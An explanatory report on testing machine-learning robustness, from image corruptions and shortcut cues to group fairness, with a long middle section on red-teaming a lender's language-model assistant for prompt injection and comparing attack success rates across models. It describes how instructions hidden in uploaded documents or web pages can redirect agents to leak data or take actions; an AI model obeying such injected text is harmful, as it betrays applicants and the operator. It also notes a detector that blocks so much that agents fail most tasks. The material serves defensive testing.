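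Some summaries compare a model with an older network, AlexNet, so that severe faults do not dominate the total. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two versions. One divides the model's error rate on corrupted images by AlexNet's, and the other subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing. The two versions can give different results. Suppose a fault raises a new model's error rate from 10% to 40% and AlexNet's from 45% to 75%. The first calculation gives 40/75, or 0.53, which suggests that the new model is far more robust. The second gives 30/30, or 1, because both error rates rose by 30 percentage points.

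For the lender, a corruption test could blank out 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of optional fields. The specification requires the model to work with 5% blank, and the 10% test shows how close it is to failing. Where the blanks fall matters as much as how many there are. If 10,000 applications have ten optional fields each, a 5% test creates 5,000 blanks. Spread at random, they average one for every two applications. In practice, self-employed applicants may skip every question about an employer. If all 5,000 blanks fell on 1,000 self-employed applicants, each would have five, and the model might perform poorly on their applications even though it passed the random test.

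Corruption tests can predict real performance when they simulate faults that occur in real data. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved results on real blurry photographs. They also cite models that were robust to corruptions but not to images from a different collection, and a training method that made models more robust on standard photographs but less robust on satellite images.

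If a model fails when its data is altered by a realistic amount, that is a good reason to repair it, but a pass shows only that the model can handle the fault the tester imitated. Adding noise to scans does not show whether a model will work on scans from another hospital, which may differ in resolution, contrast and how staff position patients. Blanking fields in loan data does not show how a model will perform if a recession changes which borrowers repay. To test this, the lender needs loans from an earlier recession, and even those may be misleading if lending rules have changed since.

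### Removing or swapping a suspected cue

A model may rely on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so after deployment. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis. The ink would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including image backgrounds, rare words and the rules of thumb that doctors follow. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and those orders partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

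One test is to remove information that the task requires. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model trained on both sentences was 89.4% accurate. The same kind of model trained without the first sentence was 61.6% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The correct answer depends on both sentences, so the model must have inferred many answers from the wording of the second sentence alone.

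This proves that the data contain a shortcut, but it doesn't show how much the original model uses it, because the one-sentence figure comes from a separately trained model. To measure that, a tester has to change the inputs to the finished model.

A robustness test can swap cues, such as background noise, between classes. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested systems that learn to recognise a sound from one or five examples of each class. In the hardest version, the background noise of a new recording more often matched examples from the wrong classes. Accuracy fell when backgrounds no longer matched the right class, and fell further as misleading matches became more common.

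The lender could run a similar test on the code that identifies the broker who submitted each application. It would swap codes between pairs of applications, leave everything else the same, and count how many decisions change. If 400 out of 10,000 change, then 4% of decisions depend on the broker. The lender would have to judge whether that is reasonable, since some brokers may send riskier borrowers.

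A model can also fail such tests because the altered input looks unnatural, rather than because it relied on the cue. Testers can check for this by removing or swapping something equally prominent that should not matter. If accuracy falls just as much, the original test does not show that the model relied on the cue.

### Equally accurate models can fail differently

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce models that score almost the same on ordinary test data but have learned different rules. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" when it can produce many such models.

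The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed only in these random choices. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones, and copies that did well on one type of corruption did not reliably do well on another. A copy chosen for its accuracy on pixelated photographs might therefore not do well on blurred ones.

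They found a similar problem in medical images. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra variation was expected, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain all of it. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed on the new one.

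The most detailed example uses hospital records from 703,782 patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The versions used three network designs with five random starts each, and all performed about equally well on ordinary test records. The team suspected the model was using hospital routine as well as the patients' condition, because staff usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients they are worried about.

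To check, the team shifted each patient's record to a different time of day. In a second test, they also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the versions differed more from one another, especially when the team made both changes. They also compared two versions that differed only in their random starting point. The changes altered many of each version's warnings, but mostly for different patients and at different times. The removed blood tests do contain some medical information, so some of the fall in performance was reasonable. The disagreement between versions is harder to justify, because a hospital choosing by test score would have had no reason to prefer either.

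Repeating this for a small model takes a validator little compute. The lender could train ten versions, test each on the time split, the blank fields and the broker swap, and report the average and spread of the results. If it then picks the version with the best stress results, it needs fresh data to estimate how good that version is, because its lead may be partly luck. A good result applies only to the version tested, so the lender has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains.

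### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

For a time, research suggested that testers could rank models without data from the new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted sets, but the models that did best on the ordinary sets also did best on the shifted ones. Plotted against each other on rescaled axes, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.995 for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

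Such a line also gives a fairer measure of robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh use the term "effective robustness" for the difference between a model's accuracy under shift and the accuracy its ordinary score would predict. If models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically score 80% after a shift, one that scores 83% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

These results are consistent with the finding that equally accurate models can fail differently. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. A line can fit well across that range and still be too imprecise to separate models whose accuracy differs by a tenth of a point. Validators usually have to choose between models with similar accuracy.

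The line also does not hold in some of the cases that matter most. On the tumour images, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The pattern was also weaker for some artificial corruptions, including random noise. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which one accuracy fell as the other rose, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score meant missing the one that was most accurate on the shifted data.

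Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that even where the line appears to hold, it often results from averaging over very different cases. In one of their examples, described in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, models examined chest X-rays from two hospitals. Some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, but their average performance across all of the second hospital's patients looked good.

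Salaudeen and colleagues used a program to search for groups of cases on which the pattern fails, so some of the groups it found could be due to chance. A hospital can check a group by defining it in advance, for example as patients X-rayed in bed, and testing the models on new patients who fit the definition.

Validators should therefore choose between models using data that have already shifted. Koh and colleagues kept two shifted datasets for this, one for choosing settings and another for the final result. The lender could train on loans from 2021 to 2023, choose a model using those from 2024, and leave the 2025 loans untouched until the final test.

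## Testing systems built on language models

The lender's loan model produces a score, and the lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid. Suppose the lender also builds an assistant on a language model to answer applicants' questions, read the documents they upload, look up applications, mark documents as received and send emails. The assistant's output may be a paragraph or an action, and a tester has to decide what would make either wrong.

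Many replies to "Can I pay the loan off early?" would be acceptable, so the tester writes requirements instead of a single correct answer. For example, the reply must mention the fee and must not promise to waive it. The reply also varies between runs, because a language model usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Because the question is text, the tester has no useful numerical limit on how much to change it.

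The uploaded documents add a security problem. The assistant receives the lender's instructions, the applicant's question and the payslip as one stretch of text, and it may follow an instruction that someone has put in the payslip. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for the model Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent processes during a task. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. The user may be innocent in a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

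### Rewording and repeated runs

A stability test measures how often harmless changes in wording spoil an answer. The tester could take 200 questions and write ten versions of each, some reworded and some with typing errors. Two people would then check that each version keeps the original meaning. A typing error that turns $3,000 into $300 changes the question, so the tester would discard that version.

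The tester also asks each original question ten times. If 4% of those replies and 9% of the replies to the altered versions are wrong, the new wording accounts for about 5 points, and the other 4 points would have occurred without it. The tester needs the same comparison when counting questions that fail at least once, because a question that the model gets wrong at random 5% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, even if rewording it has no effect.

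Two different faults can produce the same average. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 replies to altered questions are wrong. Ten questions may have failed in all ten versions, in which case the assistant probably lacks some information that the lender can supply. Or 100 questions may have failed in one version each, so that only half of the 200 questions were answered correctly every time. The report should therefore give the average, the share of questions answered correctly in every version, and the number of versions. In medicine, rewording may also cause more errors for some patients than for others.

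### Forbidden outcomes

The hostile part of the test needs a list of outcomes that must not happen, however a request is worded. For the lender's assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Forbidden outcome | How the tester detects it |
|---|---|
| Revealing another applicant's details | Plant invented records and search every reply and email for them |
| Sending a document outside the lender | Read the log of outgoing emails |
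| Marking a missing document as received | Compare the database before and after each run |
| Promising approval or an interest rate | An automatic grader reads the replies, and people check a sample |

For each outcome, the tester tries hostile requests from the user and then hostile instructions in every kind of material that outsiders can supply. The assistant should have its real tools and permissions but run in an isolated copy of the lender's systems filled with invented records. Anthropic considers injected instructions especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, and a test without the tools would miss that combination.

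The safeguards around a model can also matter more than the model itself. Anthropic tested several models in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded at least once in 71 scenarios. None succeeded after Anthropic turned on a mode that checks incoming material for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions.

An assistant that refuses every request would avoid all four outcomes in the table, so testers also have to measure whether an assistant still does its job. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates an agent's success on ordinary tasks from its success on the same kind of task when hostile content is present. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a detector called PromptGuard that discards every document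 it flags, including any data the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent using PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of users' tasks.

### Checking the grader

A program can check whether a system sent an email outside the organization, but deciding whether a reply promised approval takes judgement. Testers usually use another language model for this because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies. The grading model's errors then affect the test results.

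Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies break a rule, a true rate of 0.5%. The grader catches 90% of the violations but also marks 1% of acceptable replies. It marks 45 real violations and about 100 acceptable replies, so the tester reports a rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the truth. Someone who knows both of the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

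With the unrounded reported rate of 1.445%, this gives (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.5%.

The tester estimates those rates by comparing the grader's marks with human labels. People need to read replies that the grader passed as well as ones it marked, to find the violations it missed. That takes many labels when violations are rare. As with the lender's audit of 300 applications, finding no violations in 300 passed replies is consistent with a rate of up to 1%, which would be about 100 replies here, or twice the real total. A check that needs fewer labels is to write some violations, mix them in, and count how many the grader catches. Two people should also label the same replies independently, because if they often disagree, the rule is too vague for any grader to apply.

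### Why attempts must be counted

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who can try again. The same calculation applies to the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 63% of the scenarios will appear broken after a hundred attempts at each, even if no attack worked.

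In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so a tester can't calculate the success rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one.

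Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5 show the same clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If the successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would be expected to break about 27 scenarios at least once, but it broke only 13. A report should give both the success rate and the number of scenarios broken, because 0.56% alone sounds negligible even though the attacker broke about a third of the scenarios.

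These counts are noisy even with 200 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 8 of the 40 scenarios on its own and in 11 with an added safeguard that inspects incoming material. The safeguard is unlikely to have made the model fail more often, so the difference is more likely due to chance. A tester should repeat the whole run before concluding that a safeguard helps or harms.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can also reach many agents in a single attempt by placing an instruction on a public web page. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% of them obey, the attacker gains control of 20 agents. The lender's specification already allows a fraudster 150 applications a month, each with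 its own documents, so testers should make at least 150 attempts to produce each forbidden outcome.

### Prompt-injection results from 2026

The largest set of human attacks comes from a public competition. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack met the competition's criteria for concealment.

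The security firm Gray Swan then built a benchmark of 28 new scenarios with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Gray Swan also publishes its test results for many developers' models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's injection figures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) adds a test in which the attacker revises each injection after seeing how the agent responds.

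| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 5.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Coding scenarios, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Browser scenarios, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) |
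| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 9 of 129 (7%) |
| Revised injections, *BrowseSafe++* | Sonnet 5 | 64 | 30.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 65.2% |
| Tracker, reported by iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% |

Anthropic's figures in the table are all for models without added safeguards, and those for the coding and browser scenarios are for models using extended thinking. Anthropic tested rival models on the Gray Swan benchmark through their public services, which may include safeguards. If anything, this makes the comparison unfavourable to Claude, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

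Sonnet 5's four results in the table range from 5.9% to 30.7%, and it does worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark but better on coding. The tools an agent uses can make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that attackers who reached it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Buyers can't apply a developer's figure for one product to another that uses different tools.

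OpenAI's results also vary with how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. In its system card for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls that model significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

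The tracker's results give reason for caution to anyone planning to run an open model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Gemini 4 Argon did best, but Nvidia's open Nemotron model failed almost every time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan has ties to model developers, since it also supplies the automated attacker that Anthropic used for its coding tests and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. However, it says it pays for its public evaluations itself, and Nvidia's model came last on injection.

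### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Defences tested only on fixed prompts have often failed against attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* measured the difference on 1,024 tasks and seven agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them and make up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

Part of that rise comes from more attempts. For the agent built on Kimi K2, 64 independent tries at the original rate of 0.59% would produce at least one success 32% of the time, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain its 95.41%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the 30.66% that the attacker achieved, so its result is no evidence that revising the attacks helped. The fixed attacks still put the two most robust agents in the wrong order. Sonnet 5 failed four times as often as GPT-5.5 on the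 original injections, but less than half as often on the revised ones.

A large stock of successful attacks may also contain little variety. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The test was small enough that this difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. A tester who reports thousands of attacks should say how many different methods they represent.

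Attacks that work on a robust model are especially useful for testing others. In the public competition, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Attacks that have beaten robust models are therefore a good starting set for the lender, followed by an attacker who can adapt to the assistant itself. Anthropic's coding tests only partly included this second step, because the automated attacker had trained on earlier models and then used what it had learned on Opus 5.

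### Whether guardrails could ever be complete

Opus 5 withstood every attack in the 129 browser scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. Each scenario also allowed only ten attempts.

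*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues that no test could justify a claim of complete protection. Vassilev, the lead researcher on the NIST taxonomy of attacks, published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST presents the article as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitoring that keep a model within its operator's policy.

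The proof, which he also set out in a preprint in December 2025, treats a prompt as a string of characters of any length. A policy blocks some of these strings. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can make one longer without changing what it asks for. Guardrails appear as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument then adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

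1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
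4. This program is short. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever finished, 10,020 bits would have produced a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The program can therefore never finish, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

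Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any guardrail policy does not follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can recognise a hostile prompt without knowing the shortest program that would print it. Every prompt in the argument is also, by definition, one that the policy blocks.

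A guardrail that blocks everything is a simple counterexample, because it is a single rule that no prompt gets past. The lender could also let applicants choose only from 50 prepared questions. To be valid, the claim therefore needs the further premise that the system must remain useful for open-ended requests. A similar result is better established for prompts that contain code. No program can decide correctly, for every other program, whether running it will ever do a particular thing. A filter that has to judge arbitrary code must therefore sometimes let harmful code through, block harmless code or fail to reach a decision.

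Real models also limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but it has a gap too. The theorem needs a true statement that the checker cannot prove. If short programs can produce every blocked prompt, the statement in step 1 is false for all of them, yet he counts the checker's failure to prove it as a success for the theorem. A long enough list could in principle label every possible prompt correctly, but nobody could compile it. Vassilev himself says that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string within the length limit. Both this practical limit and the failure of all 13 models in the public competition are stronger reasons to doubt complete protection than either theorem.

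Even a sound proof that hostile prompts always exist would not establish how hard they are to find. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding them. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, an attacker needed about 14 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. That is a real improvement, though an attacker can easily automate 180 attempts.

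The proof also does not show how much harm a successful prompt does. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised injections against Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the goal was only to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% of tasks where the goal was to change something in an application. A wrong answer can still do harm if someone relies on it, but the operator can directly limit the damage from actions by giving the agent fewer permissions.

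Vassilev makes three recommendations, which are sensible even if the proof fails. Organisations should keep red teams, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly searching for new hostile prompts. They should update the guardrails whenever the red teams find one, which requires continuous retesting. They should also plan how to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. NIST's stated aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

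The experiment with the two attack tools suggests some caution about the updates, since adding thousands of similar prompts may close only a few holes. The third recommendation doesn't depend on predicting the attack. If the lender's assistant can open only the current applicant's file and email only that applicant's verified address, an instruction hidden in a payslip cannot make it send anyone else's records, however it is worded.

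## Measuring robustness separately for each group

The lender's specification calls for separate results for groups A and B. Clean accuracy is 95% in both, so an ordinary test shows no difference between them. Now suppose that an attack overturns 5% of group A's correct predictions and 30% of group B's:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a month | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
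| Clean accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct predictions overturned | 5% | 30% | 6.25% |
| Accuracy under attack | 90.3% | 66.5% | 89.1% |

Group A loses 4.75 percentage points, just within the specification's limit of 5, while group B loses 28.5. This difference isn't visible in the overall figure because 95% of the applications come from group A.

Two equally accurate groups can differ this much if one group's scores lie closer to the threshold, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on. In the loan score worked out by hand, an attacker could move a score by up to 1.05. The results above would follow if 5% of group A's correctly decided applications and 30% of group B's scored within 1.05 of the threshold.

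### Comparing each group's loss

A gap that appears under attack may have existed beforehand. Suppose another model is 95% accurate for group A and 85% for group B on unaltered applications, and 90% and 80% accurate under attack. The gap is 10 points in both tests, so the attack created none of it. The lender still has a problem, but making the model more robust would not solve it. To find the part that a change is responsible for, the tester subtracts one loss from the other:

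gap created by the change = group B's loss − group A's loss

For the first model this is 28.5 − 4.75 = 23.75 points, which is the whole gap.

Losses in percentage points can mislead when groups start with different accuracies. If a model is 95% accurate for group A and 70% for group B, and an attack overturns a tenth of the correct predictions in each, group A loses 9.5 points and group B loses 7. The gap narrows from 25 points to 22.5, although correct predictions are equally fragile in both groups. A report should therefore give both the share of correct predictions overturned and the loss in points.

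The test also has to be equally hard for both groups. If a tester picks an attack's settings by their average effect, the choice depends mostly on group A, and the attack may be too weak for group B's applications. To guard against this, the tester can add steps and restarts until each group's accuracy levels off. The units of the perturbation budget also affect how hard the test is for each group. If one standard deviation of income is $20,000, a limit of 0.3 standard deviations lets income change by $6,000, which is 10% of a $60,000 salary but 20% of a $30,000 one.

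### Robustness bias

Nanda and colleagues call this kind of difference robustness bias. Their definition uses each person's distance from the decision boundary, meaning the size of the smallest change that would alter the prediction. For a group P and a distance τ,

robustness bias = | share of P's correct predictions farther than τ from the boundary − the same share for everyone else |

When τ is set to the attacker's budget, 95% of the first loan model's correct predictions for group A are safe from the attacker, compared with 70% for group B, so the robustness bias is 25 percentage points. These figures assume that the attack found every harmful change.

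The bias depends on the model as well as the data. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that label every point in the same set correctly. One leaves 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses vulnerable to attack, while the other leaves 30% of each.

To avoid choosing a single τ, they also plot the share of predictions beyond τ as τ grows, and compare the areas under the groups' curves. This summary needs care for three reasons:

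- The plotted share is out of everyone in the group, including people the model gets wrong anyway. If 90% of correct predictions are safe in two groups with clean accuracies of 95% and 80%, the plotted shares are 85.5% and 72%. The difference comes entirely from clean accuracy.
- Equal areas can hide a gap at the distance that matters. Suppose everyone in group A is 0.3 from the boundary, while half of group B is at 0.1 and half at 0.5. The areas are equal, but a change of 0.2 can overturn half of group B's predictions and none of group A's.
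- The printed formula adds up the curves of all the other groups. With more than two groups, it makes sense only as their average, which is presumably what the team calculated.

A lender that already has a budget in its specification should report the bias at that budget.

The distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary can't be measured directly, so Nanda and colleagues made an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper estimate they used two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted label. Such a change has crossed the boundary, so the boundary can't be farther away than the size of the change. For the lower estimate they used the certified radius from randomised smoothing.

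Upper estimates alone can't show how large the gap between two groups could be. Suppose a tester knows that between 80% and 95% of group A's correct predictions are safe, and between 65% and 78% of group B's. The gap could be as small as 2 points (80 − 78) or as large as 30 (95 − 65). The two methods don't quite provide such ranges, because a smoothing certificate covers the voting classifier and an attack tests the original network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against relying much on comparisons between the two methods.

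### Evidence from photographs of faces

Nanda and colleagues looked for robustness bias in two collections of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two collections of faces, Adience and UTKFace. For the faces, the models predicted each person's age group. They were 66% to 71% accurate on UTKFace, which has 23,708 photographs labelled by age, gender and race.

Photographs labelled "black" were closer to the decision boundary than the rest in every model trained on UTKFace, and those labelled "asian" were farther away. Because this pattern held across networks with different designs, the team attributes part of it to the data. Some age groups were more robust than average in one network and less robust in another, which suggests that those differences come from the model. On Adience, robustness was almost the same for men and women.

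Five of the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, and they already showed some bias after one pass through the face data. A small network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage. The team concludes that pre-training introduces biases, but this is weak evidence because the small network was still close to guessing. Once fully trained, it was also less robust on black faces, so pre-training can't be the whole explanation.

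The team checked the estimates on linear models, for which they could calculate the distances exactly. They made 151 comparisons of one class or group with the rest of the data. The attacks correctly identified the more robust side in 125 comparisons (83%) and smoothing did so in 101 (67%), while guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the errors may come from comparisons where the gap was so small that a tiny error in the estimate could reverse it. The check is also limited evidence about groups of people, because 143 of the 151 comparisons were for output classes, such as a kind of object or an age bracket.

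These results show that robustness bias can occur between groups of people, but not how common or how large it is in deployed systems. Nanda and colleagues note that guessing age from a face is a flawed task, and they call the race and gender labels reductive. Their definition requires one group to be "significantly" closer to the boundary but sets no threshold, so a validator has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

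Robustness can differ between groups even without an attacker. In *Expanding Robustness in Responsible AI for Novel Bias Mitigation*, Dooley (2023) audited face detection systems, which find faces in a picture without identifying anyone. Dooley added common kinds of image noise to photographs from four collections and tested commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with three academic detectors. The audit compared results by age, gender and skin type and found biases in these systems.

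This audit is closer to ordinary use than the attacks on age classifiers, since anyone can take a grainy photograph. If the lender uses applicants' photographs to check their identity, it should test the detector on clean and noisy photographs of each group. A detector that misses 2% of group B's clean photographs and 10% of the noisy ones has a different fault from one that misses 10% of both.

### Output classes and groups of people

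Many papers on "robust fairness" compare a model's output classes, such as "cat" and "automobile", rather than groups of people. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a robustness score for each class in 22 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" was the strongest in 10. They cite earlier work in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes.

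Such differences can matter a great deal. Shah and colleagues give the example of a driving system that is robust on average but has almost no robustness when recognising pedestrians. They don't show whether the system recognises some pedestrians less reliably than others.

In the lender's case, the classes are people who will repay and people who will default. Suppose the two groups are equally represented in each class, and that after an attack 95% of the correct predictions for group A and 65% of those for group B remain correct, whatever the class. Both classes then keep 80% of their correct predictions, so comparing classes doesn't reveal the difference between groups. Now suppose that robustness depends on class instead, and that 95% of correct predictions about repayers and 65% of those about defaulters remain correct, whatever the group. If defaulters make up 20% of group A's correct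 predictions and 50% of group B's, then group A keeps 89% of its correct predictions and group B keeps 80%. The difference between classes produces a difference between groups because the groups' base rates differ.

Shah and colleagues also found that more robust models tended to have a wider range between the scores of their strongest and weakest classes. Scale may explain part of this, because doubling every class's score would double the range without changing the ratios between them. The study's measures include the range, the lowest score and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They would work equally well on groups of people, and a validator would only have to sort the test cases by group instead of by class.

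### Fairness measures when the base rate changes

A change in a group's base rate can alter some fairness measures even if the model treats each kind of case as before. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share receiving a positive prediction. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in their true positive rates. Equalised odds is stricter, requiring both true and false positive rates to match. Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group.

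Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use the example of a hospital where a disease becomes more common in one group of patients and stays as common as before in another. Suppose its test has the same rates as the disease test described earlier, 80% true positives and 10% false positives, in both groups. The share of a group that receives a positive prediction is then

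base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If the base rate in one group rises from 20% to 40%, its figures change like this:

| Measure | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictions | 24% | 38% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 86% |

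If the other group's rate stays at 20%, the demographic parity gap grows from 0 to 14 percentage points, while the equal opportunity gap remains 0. The hospital has no reason to correct the demographic parity gap, because more people in the first group are ill. But a company that had promised equal rates of positive predictions would break that promise without changing the model.

The equal opportunity gap stays at 0 only if the distribution of inputs among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. Milder disease among the new patients would break this assumption. An attack also breaks it, because it changes people's inputs without changing their outcomes. A model that met equalised odds on clean data may therefore fail to meet it under attack.

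Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can keep demographic parity after such a change only in special cases. With two groups, the change in base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates must be the same for both. They also suggest in a remark that parity is preserved if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this is not generally true. Suppose one group has a base rate of 20% and the rates above, while the other has a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 18%. Both receive 24% positive predictions. After both base rates double, the first group receives 38% and the second 30%.

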